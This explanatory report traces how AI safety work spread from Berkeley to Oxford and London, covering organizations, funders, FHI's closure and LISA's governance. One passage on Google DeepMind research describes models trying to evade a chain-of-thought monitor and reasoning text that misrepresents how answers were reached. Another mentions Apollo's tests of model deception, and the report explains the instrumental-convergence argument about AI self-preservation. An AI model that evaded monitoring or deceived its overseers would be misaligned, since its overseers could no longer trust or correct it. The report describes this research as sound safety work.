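# AI safety work outside the Bay Area, from Oxford and London to Boston and Washington

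## What was concentrated in Berkeley, and what would it mean for that to change?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including misuse by people and the loss of human control over AI systems. It includes technical work such as alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It also includes AI governance, which concerns the laws, institutions and norms that steer how AI is built and used. In the late 2010s, much of this work and much of the social world around it were in Berkeley, California, a university city across the bay from San Francisco. Oxford was already a center too, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. London, Washington, Boston and several smaller cities have since gained research groups,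 government bodies, shared offices or training programs.

Two communities gave the field many of its early people and much of its money. The rationalist community is a social and intellectual network that grew around the website LessWrong and its interest in reasoning and AI risk. LessWrong came out of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's own history. Effective altruism is a movement, begun largely in Oxford, whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Malaria nets and deworming were its early staples. It remains a small part of global health charity, but it dominates AI safety, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports, partly because its donors took the risk seriously so early. (Transformer, a publication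 about AI, gets most of its own funding from one of those donors.)

The AI safety field overlaps with the rationalist and effective altruist communities but is not the same as either. Someone can attend rationalist meetups for years and never work on AI, an effective altruist may give only to global health, and a computer science professor may study alignment with no tie to either community. The overlap was greatest in Berkeley. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* describes San Francisco's effective altruists as a distinct group that overlaps with Berkeley's but has fewer rationalists and fewer people focused on AI.

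### The Berkeley organizations

MIRI is the oldest of them. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such a system's values might not match human ones, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics. It also held workshops for visiting researchers and, through a program called MIRIx, paid for groups around the world to hold their own. MIRI (2016) described its aim as a "deeper and more formal understanding" of smarter-than-human systems and of what would make them safe. In 2017 it added more engineering-heavy work. By 2020, just before the next wave of organizations arrived, its leaders doubted that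 any of this research would produce results in time. It now works on public outreach and technical governance, and argues that AI development should stop until someone solves alignment.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on rational decision-making that draw on cognitive science, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on biases in judgment. Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, recalls founding it in Berkeley between 2011 and 2012 with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith. The workshops are not AI research, but the money came from people who cared about AI risk. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* reports that by June 2022 CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), and at least $1.6 million from the Survival and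 Flourishing Fund.

A university center followed in 2016. That August, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, announced that Open Philanthropy had granted the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch it under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Its proposed topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave, so that nobody has to write the goal down in advance. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) argued that a well-funded center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career on it, and would secure the topic a place within mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy also knew of nobody else likely to give the center substantial money soon. CHAI extended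 beyond Berkeley, as four of the seven collaborators named alongside Russell worked at Cornell or the University of Michigan.

Redwood Research and the Constellation office came last, at the very end of the period. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* dates the Berkeley nonprofit's founding to 2021. In a hiring post, Redwood said its main business was applied alignment research and that it also ran Constellation, a shared office where people from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center (another safety nonprofit) often worked. By May 2023, when Good Ventures' *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) recorded a $3 million grant for the office, people from roughly 20 organizations used it. Constellation is now an independent nonprofit that runs a research center in Berkeley, supports fellowships and helps founders start new safety organizations.

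The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the first trial of the training program MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) in late 2021. The organizers asked mentors on an AI safety reading course from Cambridge, England, to suggest promising participants, then interviewed the people they suggested. Those selected spent ten paid hours a week for six weeks studying a reading list, then rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor, judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original work on problems from his list. SERI expected ten to fifteen write-ups from the whole trial. Open Philanthropy recommended just over $1 million for the second cohort, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists connecting scholars with "the Berkeley alignment research community" among the program's aims. A program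 that began at Stanford and found candidates through an English reading course had become a way into the Berkeley community. It has since grown a great deal, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years.

### Why it helped to be near

Why did people keep moving to Berkeley, an expensive city, to work on AI safety? Much of the work needs only a laptop and rented computing power, and many of its results appear free online within days.

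Hiring is a large part of the answer. Alignment was a small field with few recognized credentials, and for years most academics regarded it as fringe. Employers could not rely on degrees and journal publications as a hospital or a physics department can, so they relied on personal acquaintance. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be checked from scratch, while with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". The first MATS trial similarly took candidates on the recommendation of people who had taught them. Newcomers in Berkeley could get to know employers over a few months of lunches, while those in Denver or Warsaw had to make themselves known through blog posts.

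Shared offices sped this up. In a building with 20 organizations, a researcher can hear about a failed experiment before anyone writes it up, or about a vacancy before anyone advertises it. Some of Open Philanthropy's staff worked from Constellation, an office that Open Philanthropy paid for, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's founders, sat on Redwood's three-person board. A grantmaker who talks to a team every week knows far more about it than an application form could convey. These ties also create an obvious conflict of interest, or at least the appearance of one. Transformer's reporting raises this several times, though its sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith.

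Berkeley was also close to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in San Francisco, 13 miles away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers believe that serious work on the newest models requires a job at such a company. Transformer reports that access also varies within the companies, and that some employees say they have little more of it than academics do. Even so, a safety researcher in Berkeley could change employers, or find a collaborator inside a developer, without moving. London had some of the same advantage because Google DeepMind is there.

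Economists use the word "agglomeration" for the gains from working near others in the same trade. An employer in a cluster can find experienced applicants nearby, and a worker whose project ends can find another without moving house. Firms can share services that none could support alone, such as a specialized office with its own kitchen. Know-how also spreads faster through conversation than in print. Each arrival makes the place slightly more useful to the next, so a cluster can outlast whatever accident started it. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* attributes the region's position to "founders' effects" and, in a pun, "funder's effects", meaning that several important organizations happened to start there, or stayed for many years, and the rest built up around them.

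Clustering also has drawbacks. Transformer's main complaint is that people who share employers, funders, friends and sometimes partners can mistake agreement for evidence. Its example is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called that enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His account shows how a fashion might spread when a few nearby people control both the jobs and the grants, but it is one researcher's view of a rival approach and does not show that a more scattered field would have chosen better.

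Concentration in Berkeley also makes it harder for people who cannot move to enter the field. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for building up other cities largely for their sake, since a mid-career engineer with a settled life may never enter the field if doing so means relocating. The same essay concedes that concentration has benefits, so a new office could do net harm by keeping people from moving to an established center, even while it helps those who cannot move. Whether a new office helps the field depends on what the people in it would have done otherwise, which is hard to know. It adds people to the field if most would have stayed in ordinary software jobs, but it may only spread the field thinner if most would have gone to Berkeley.

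### Centers and reversals

In this report, a center is a city or pair of cities with several AI safety employers, a shared place to work or meet, and a way for newcomers to enter the field. Writers in the field usually say "hub", but some use that word for a single shared office, which does little for newcomers if nobody in the city is hiring. By the early 2020s Berkeley easily qualified as a center, with MIRI, CHAI and Redwood as employers, Constellation as the shared office, and MATS as the way in for newcomers.

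People who say that the concentration of AI safety work in the Bay Area (San Francisco, Berkeley and the cities around them) has "reversed" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that more people do safety work outside the Bay Area than before. A stronger claim is that a larger share of the field is outside it. The strongest is that newcomers and established researchers no longer feel drawn to the Bay Area, or no longer go there.

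The modest claim can be true while the one about share is false. Take some invented numbers:

- Year one: 200 people in the Bay Area and 100 elsewhere, so a third of the field is elsewhere.
- Year five: 600 people in the Bay Area and 200 elsewhere, so a quarter of the field is elsewhere.

The number of people working on AI safety outside the Bay Area doubled, but the field became more concentrated because the number in the Bay Area tripled. The outside share rises only when the outside headcount grows by a larger factor than the Bay Area's, so growth in London or Boston doesn't show that the field is spreading out unless it is compared with growth in San Francisco and Berkeley. The share also depends on who counts as a safety worker. Including safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic raises San Francisco's share, while including civil servants raises the share of capital cities.

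A city's share of the field also doesn't show who is moving in or out. London could train newcomers so quickly that its share rises every year, and still lose its most experienced people to Berkeley every summer. Evidence about who moves where is scarcer than headcounts and often anecdotal. In an early example, *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018) describes how Seattle's rationalist group lost at least half a dozen members, some of them organizers, in under two years as money flowed into Berkeley's institutions. The group's regular reading group stopped for more than a year. The same writer later said, in *Changes in Community Dynamics*, that he had changed his mind about much of that post.

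More recent evidence that Berkeley attracts people from elsewhere is easy to find but hard to weigh. Constellation's staff include a former official of the British government's AI Security Institute, the person who built up MATS's London program and the former head of Meridian, an organization in Cambridge, England. However, a staff page lists only the people who joined, and anyone who left Berkeley for London over the same period would appear on another organization's page.

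MATS offers a slightly better test, because it now operates in both Berkeley and London. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a notice for applicants, said most should expect to work in Berkeley. Some fellows with mentors in Britain might work from the London office, which was also a fallback for anyone who could not get an American visa. Because location depended on mentors' preferences, it is better evidence of where established researchers had settled by 2026 than of where newcomers would have chosen to live.

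## How did Oxford become an early center, and what is left after its main institute closed?

Oxford became a center for AI safety through a gift with a much broader purpose. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, recounts how Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow there, had urged the university's development office to use some of the money for research on humanity's long-term prospects. A small part of the gift went to the new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which initially had three years of funding but lasted nineteen. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists whom Bostrom tried to shield from the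 usual pressures of academic life. They did not have to teach and, over time, had less and less need to publish in journals.

The Oxford philosophers and the Berkeley rationalists came out of the same small online group, years before either had much money. Bostrom, Sandberg and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had all belonged to the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities. In November 2006 FHI helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong later grew. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom co-wrote a paper on the ethics of AI.

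In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, including a project that the European Union paid for, and Sandberg admits that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to cover the bills. They also studied existential risks, meaning dangers that could drive humanity extinct or permanently destroy its potential. Asteroids and nuclear war already had their own experts, but hardly anyone in academia studied such dangers as a single subject.

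### How AI took over the agenda

AI was one of many topics until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI grew until it displaced the others and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, while Bostrom was writing the book. Attendees received an early manuscript, and speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind in London.

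The case for worrying about such systems draws on two claims from earlier papers by FHI researchers. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be far cleverer than any person and still pursue something worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and keep themselves running, because those things help with almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system that is told to increase a paperclip factory's output and can improve itself to do so. It has no ill will toward people, but its goal gives it no reason to stop before it has turned the whole earth into paperclip factories. If both claims are right, a capable machine with a badly chosen goal is dangerous even when it works exactly as designed.

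Some of the dissent came from inside the institute. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 FHI report that many uses of AI need no single agent with goals of its own, and that an economy of separate AI services might bring most of the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks. Seth Baum, who works at another institute for catastrophic risk, told Ough that paperclip-style forecasts now look outdated because AI seems to be developing as many systems rather than one, though he said this could change. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks a good part of the institute's research was of low quality. She also thinks that sorting existential risks into separate categories, such as AI and pandemics, draws attention away from the institutions and incentives that produce all of them.

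FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Researchers there studied how to keep an AI system isolated, make it accept interruption, and let it learn people's values through inverse reinforcement learning, which CHAI in Berkeley also proposed to study. They deliberately published at AI conferences, partly because many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in the subject. After his time at FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Developers later used the method in every major language model.

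Other staff asked what governments and companies should do, reasoning that a technical solution is little use if developers have no incentive to adopt it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between AI projects in which taking precautions slows a team down. They found that a winner-take-all race may push teams to rush. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team. Its members wrote one of the field's first research agendas, a study of China's AI capabilities, and a proposal for a "windfall clause" under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits widely.

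### Money, recruits and effective altruism

The success of *Superintelligence* changed FHI's finances. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, and the rest came from private donors and Amlin, a reinsurance company for which FHI studied risk models. By Sandberg's figures, these sources contributed a little over £4 million in total. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged.

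FHI used the money to bring people into the field. From 2018, its Research Scholars Programme gave promising young people two years at the institute to learn and find a topic. FHI also funded doctoral students across the university, in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Contracts usually lasted two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that about 30% of those hired were offered an extension. He says universities find it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. Such contracts would also have put off mid-career academics with families and secure jobs elsewhere.

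Effective altruism grew up alongside FHI and shared some of its people. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who spent most of his career at the institute, had calculated that health programs in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude. A donor who picks carelessly can therefore lose 99% of the good the money might have done. In 2009 Ord met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and they talked for five hours in a graveyard. The two went on to launch Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income. MacAskill later co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Over the next decade FHI helped persuade many effective altruists of Bostrom's view that protecting the long-run future matters most, and the movement's donors later paid for most of the institute's work.

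FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012 and became its first executive director.

### The closure

FHI began to decline soon after its peak. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but FHI could not replace most of the people who left, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

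In 2021 the governance team left the university to become an independent nonprofit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the scholars program, resigned that August with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticized his management. By June 2022, when senior administrator Tanya Singh left, FHI's headcount had dropped to its 2017 level. FHI had meanwhile moved into Trajan House, an office on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits.

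Two scandals followed. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was planning to give large sums to effective altruist causes, lost his business in late 2022 amid revelations of fraud. FHI staff had been among those who traveled between Oxford and his base in the Bahamas that summer. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had written in 1996 that claimed Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was about to publish it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August 2023 told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

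He returned not long before the institute closed. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, found out about the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to give back his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Which causes are documented?

In its parting statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform". Sandberg calls it "gradual suffocation". As evidence, he cites a joke unit that one administrator invented, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails.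 It took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

The university has said much less. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article by Ough from November 2024, prints its whole statement. Oxford said that it regularly reviews how best to organize its research, that it had decided to close FHI after such a review, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably carry on the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Bostrom says officials privately gave him a more specific reason, that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He also says he asked whether the email had played a part and was told it had not. Oxford has neither confirmed nor disputed his account.

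Bostrom's version of the official reason fits surprisingly well with Sandberg's complaint, since Sandberg partly blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires for the unspent grant. Both accounts describe a small administration that could not cope with a large, fast-moving institute, but they differ on whether the faculty could have coped if it had wanted to. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to stifle FHI, and several said the worst of it began when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment, and no document Ough cites shows what the faculty intended.

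FHI's own part in the breakdown is better established, because people who were loyal to the institute admit it. Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how colleagues would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Cotton-Barratt argued in his letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offenses were small, such as using Gmail when the university wanted Outlook, traveling without risk assessments, and once leaving the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's forgotten SIM card. FHI made things worse when it bypassed the faculty and asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy.

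The scandals that outside critics have cited as an explanation could not have started FHI's decline. The freeze began in 2020, about two years before Bankman-Fried's business collapsed and more than two years before anyone outside a defunct mailing list was discussing Bostrom's email. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggests that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected the university's attitude. That is a guess, though either scandal could have made the university less willing to rescue an institute that was already shrinking. Lack of money was not the cause either, since FHI had millions of pounds that it could not spend.

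### The price of a university address

FHI would probably never have started anywhere but Oxford, because Martin was giving to the university and Bostrom's job there let him ask for a donation. The Oxford affiliation also gave respectability to a subject that most academics found eccentric, and it must have helped when Parliament or the United Nations was choosing whom to invite. Staff valued the affiliation enough that they hesitated to leave even when things were going badly. They considered moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics faculty, or leaving the university, but did none of these.

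University rules hampered FHI more as it grew. It had to follow university pay scales and hire through panels that favored conventional academic records, and it found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments outside philosophy. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who led an FHI project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, was offered philanthropic money to extend his forecasts to the whole world. He never extended them, because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant and use it to pay outside software engineers.

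Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the end most FHI staff were not philosophers, so the faculty was administering a lot of work it had little reason to value. The arrangement at CHAI was less awkward from the start because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was leading a center on a problem in computer science, and a department has more reason to put up with paperwork for research it recognizes as its own.

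Ough suggested that unconventional institutes may survive in a university if they learn to look conventional, citing Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was younger and more scholarly than FHI and had outlasted it. GPI studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy, economics and psychology. It published heavily in peer-reviewed journals, ran 20 academic workshops, and sent economics trainees to places such as MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed the founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth £2,395,000 toward GPI's operating costs, in addition to earlier support in February 2023.

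GPI closed anyway, at the end of July 2025, seven years after it opened. The institute's *History of GPI* lists its publications at length but gives no reason for the closure, which may have had nothing to do with the faculty. Still, Oxford now has no surviving example to show that publishing in journals and staying on good terms with the faculty would have saved FHI.

### What remains in Oxford

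The governance team that left FHI in 2021 became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions that the philosophy faculty's administrators had imposed. He calls GovAI one of the leading institutions in its field, though he is not a neutral judge of a former colleague's project. GovAI kept hiring after leaving the university, while FHI closed within three years of the team's departure.

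Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no affiliation to the university, studies how the world might manage the transition to superintelligent AI. As of 2025 it employed part of the old group, including MacAskill, Ord and the former FHI scholar Fin Moorhouse. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity also independent of the university, had been working from Trajan House, next door to FHI staff. University rules banned the FHI staff from using the building's nap room.

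Inside the university, the Oxford Martin School has an AI Governance Initiative, and Ough found Ord working on AI governance at the school in 2024. Within four months of closing FHI, the Faculty of Philosophy announced a Human-Centered AI Lab and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough notes drily that the lab sounded much like FHI with entirely new staff and more respect for classical philosophy.

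Among other FHI alumni, Sandberg joined a new research center in Stockholm, Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Leike led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Dozens of alumni now work for AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, and some Oxford academics have taken posts at the AI Security Institute in London. Neither Ough nor Sandberg counts them by city, so their accounts cannot show that London gained the most. The destinations they name suggest that people dispersed widely, though some of the best-known researchers stayed in Oxford under a different employer.

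Oxford lost much of what had made it a good place to start. FHI's scholars program, doctoral funding and summer fellowships ended when FHI closed, and GPI's fellowships and training program for economists ended a little over a year later. A newcomer can still do a doctorate at Oxford or apply to a nonprofit such as Forethought. But a young person with no record in the field can no longer spend two paid years at FHI testing an unusual idea.

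## How did London gather safety teams, companies and shared offices?

AI safety work in London began mainly inside DeepMind, a company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded there in 2010. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. At the time, hardly anyone outside MIRI and FHI worked on making such a system safe. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and later merged it with another of its research groups to form Google DeepMind.

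Some people in the field suspect that AI companies keep safety teams partly for show, to discourage regulation or to attract idealistic recruits. In a hiring post from February 2025, Google DeepMind answered that its founders cared about AGI safety in 2010, when a visible interest in the subject could only hurt their prospects. This is decent evidence of what the three founders cared about then, but much weaker evidence about Google today. The company also concedes in the post that some people who influence its decisions do not take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent business can take priority over it.

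### DeepMind's safety teams

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By 2022 it had two alignment teams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects on how an AI system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team tried a few promising methods on the largest models available. The two later became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Its leaders in 2025 included Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe, who had set up FHI's governance program.

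The team's last published size, from August 2024, was 30 to 50 people, depending on who counts as a member. This excludes Google staff who work on the safety of current products. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it may well be larger now. It has also become harder to count, because work it once did mostly by itself has spread to many other parts of Google.

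Much of its recent research concerns chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue that someone who monitors this text has a reasonable chance of noticing a harmful plan on a hard task, because the model needs the written steps. Many researchers had dismissed the text as useless for safety because it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but Shah and Farquhar reply that this tends to happen on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. The team's experiments supported their argument, as models struggled to evade a monitor when they could not finish the task without the text.

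The team has moved most of its interpretability work away from sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, after mainly negative results on practical tasks. It also now works on day-to-day problems with Gemini, Google's main AI model. It used to avoid these problems because they seemed a poor guide to future dangers, but it now expects that models fairly similar to today's could soon speed up AI research.

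The team also no longer hires only in London. In 2022 DeepMind offered its alignment jobs only there and told foreign applicants they would have to move. By February 2025 most roles could be based in San Francisco, Mountain View, London or possibly New York. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, told applicants that most people would be most productive in San Francisco or London, and gave separate application links for the United States and Britain. An engineer in the Bay Area can now join without moving, so London no longer gains every person the team hires, though it may not have lost anyone through the change.

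DeepMind's researchers also mentor people outside the company. About ten were doing substantial mentoring in early 2025, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah reasoned that the team should concentrate on research that needs Google's models, computing power or products, and leave other good ideas to people elsewhere. The mentoring gave newcomers in London a chance to work with a frontier developer's staff without first getting a job there. Farquhar and Shah report that by July 2026 many of the outside researchers the team had advised were working full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many others at Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

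Google's money also made London less dependent than Berkeley on a single philanthropic funder. Shah wrote in 2025 that he was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on his team, though he had only skimmed Open Philanthropy's list of grants. Employing a few dozen machine learning researchers and giving them large amounts of computing power is expensive, and no London charity had to raise the money.

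### The independent groups

Smaller organizations with quite different purposes followed. The oldest, the Center on Long-Term Risk, began in continental Europe in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and later moved to London. Its researchers study how advanced AI might cause suffering on a very large scale, for example through conflict between powerful systems.

Connor Leahy and several colleagues started Conjecture in London in 2022 to do alignment research and sell products to help pay for it. Apollo Research, led by Marius Hobbhahn, started in 2023 to test whether AI models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded ControlAI the same year. It is a campaign group that presses politicians to stop companies from building superintelligent AI.

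In 2015, London had few AI safety employers besides DeepMind. By late 2023, someone looking for AI safety work there could also apply to a company, a nonprofit testing group or a political campaign.

### How the shared office works

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a charity that runs a shared office, opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues set it up because training programs were turning out capable researchers faster than existing organizations could hire them, and many of these people ended up working alone on short grants. A lone researcher has nobody to help with a software package or spend ten minutes looking for the flaw in a new idea. Anyone starting an organization also has to find co-founders and set up a legal entity before a funder can send any money. An ordinary shared office solves little of this, partly because some research conversations are too sensitive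 to have around strangers.

Fox and colleagues chose London because, by their account, it was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had many engineers and scientists who wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Government officials were within half an hour's travel. Fox and colleagues were appealing for tenants and donors, so they had an incentive to make London sound attractive. Still, their point about visas has held up well, since in 2026 MATS was offering its London office to fellows who could not get into the United States.

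LISA has two kinds of member. Residents get a desk with 24-hour access, meeting rooms, lunch and dinner, and help with immigration and housing. Affiliates can come to talks and workshops. Early speakers included Stuart Russell of CHAI and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. Short-term visitors could come for free, while long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances. LISA invited good researchers to apply even if they could not pay.

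LISA planned to accept as residents mainly people who had already done good safety research or had a convincing reference, and who showed "humility and curiosity". Its staff consult applicants' former mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers, as well as an advisory board drawn from organizations already in the building, which included Hobbhahn of Apollo. This is a more formal version of the hiring by acquaintance that made Berkeley hard for outsiders to enter. It probably keeps out people who mostly want free lunches, but it also gives existing tenants a say over who joins them. Someone with an unfashionable idea and no well-known mentor might struggle to get in.

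By April 2025, LISA's listed tenants included Apollo Research; BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses; and Leap Labs, a small research company. MATS and four other training programs also used the office. Other desks went to independent researchers and people whose employers were elsewhere. Early residents included staff or students from Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College London, and at least one person each from Conjecture and Anthropic.

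Fox and colleagues anticipated the objection that if a small number of researchers do most of the valuable work, companies will hire them and leave LISA with everyone else. They replied that a resident who takes a safety job at a company counts as a success, and that many research ideas don't fit in any company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI had all hired LISA residents within the first months. Those hires suggest that the office was attracting strong people, though some of them would surely have found such jobs without it.

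### Who pays for LISA and who governs it

Open Philanthropy has made at least three grants to LISA. The first was £640,000 over two years for the shared office. It probably dates from November 2023, soon after the office opened, because Open Philanthropy's description of the second grant mentions support that month. The second, in July 2024, was £563,600 for general support, which a charity can spend largely as it chooses. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records the largest, £1,268,000 in March 2025, also for general support. The three grants total nearly £2.5 million.

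LISA also charges rent, but some of that money may come from the same funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave £845,790 to ARENA, a program that teaches machine learning engineering for alignment work and runs at LISA. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding work in London, LISA and some of its tenants could run short of money at the same time. Constellation in Berkeley faced a similar risk.

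In 2026 the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, the official register entry for LISA, listed six trustees under Charles Ciumei, a senior barrister. Two trustees come from organizations based in Berkeley, Ryan Kidd from MATS and Adam Gleave from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI. MATS uses LISA's office, and FAR.AI runs a similar one in Berkeley called FAR Labs, so both men's professional interests could sometimes conflict with LISA's.

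The two trustees with Berkeley ties cannot outvote the other four, and English charity law requires every trustee to act in the charity's interests rather than an employer's. Kidd also helped set LISA up, so his seat is not a sign of a later takeover. A trustee who knows the field well may still have more influence than one vote suggests, especially when the board discusses which kinds of research to support. The register can't show whether this happens, because it lists trustees but not their decisions. LISA's dependence on a funder based in San Francisco probably limits its independence more than either trustee does, since a board can replace a trustee much more easily than it can find another million pounds in funding.

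### Anthropic and OpenAI expand

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in mid-2023. In February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Two months later it signed a lease on its first permanent London office, in King's Cross, which has room for more than 500 people and should open in 2027. The company had around 200 London employees at the time, including engineers, researchers, salespeople and customer support staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*.

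Anthropic announced a new London office with space for 800 people a few days later, when it had slightly more than 200 in the city. The office is in the Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross where Google DeepMind and Meta also have offices. If both companies fill their buildings, together they will have about 1,300 people in London, up from 400. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that AI firms overall leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025.

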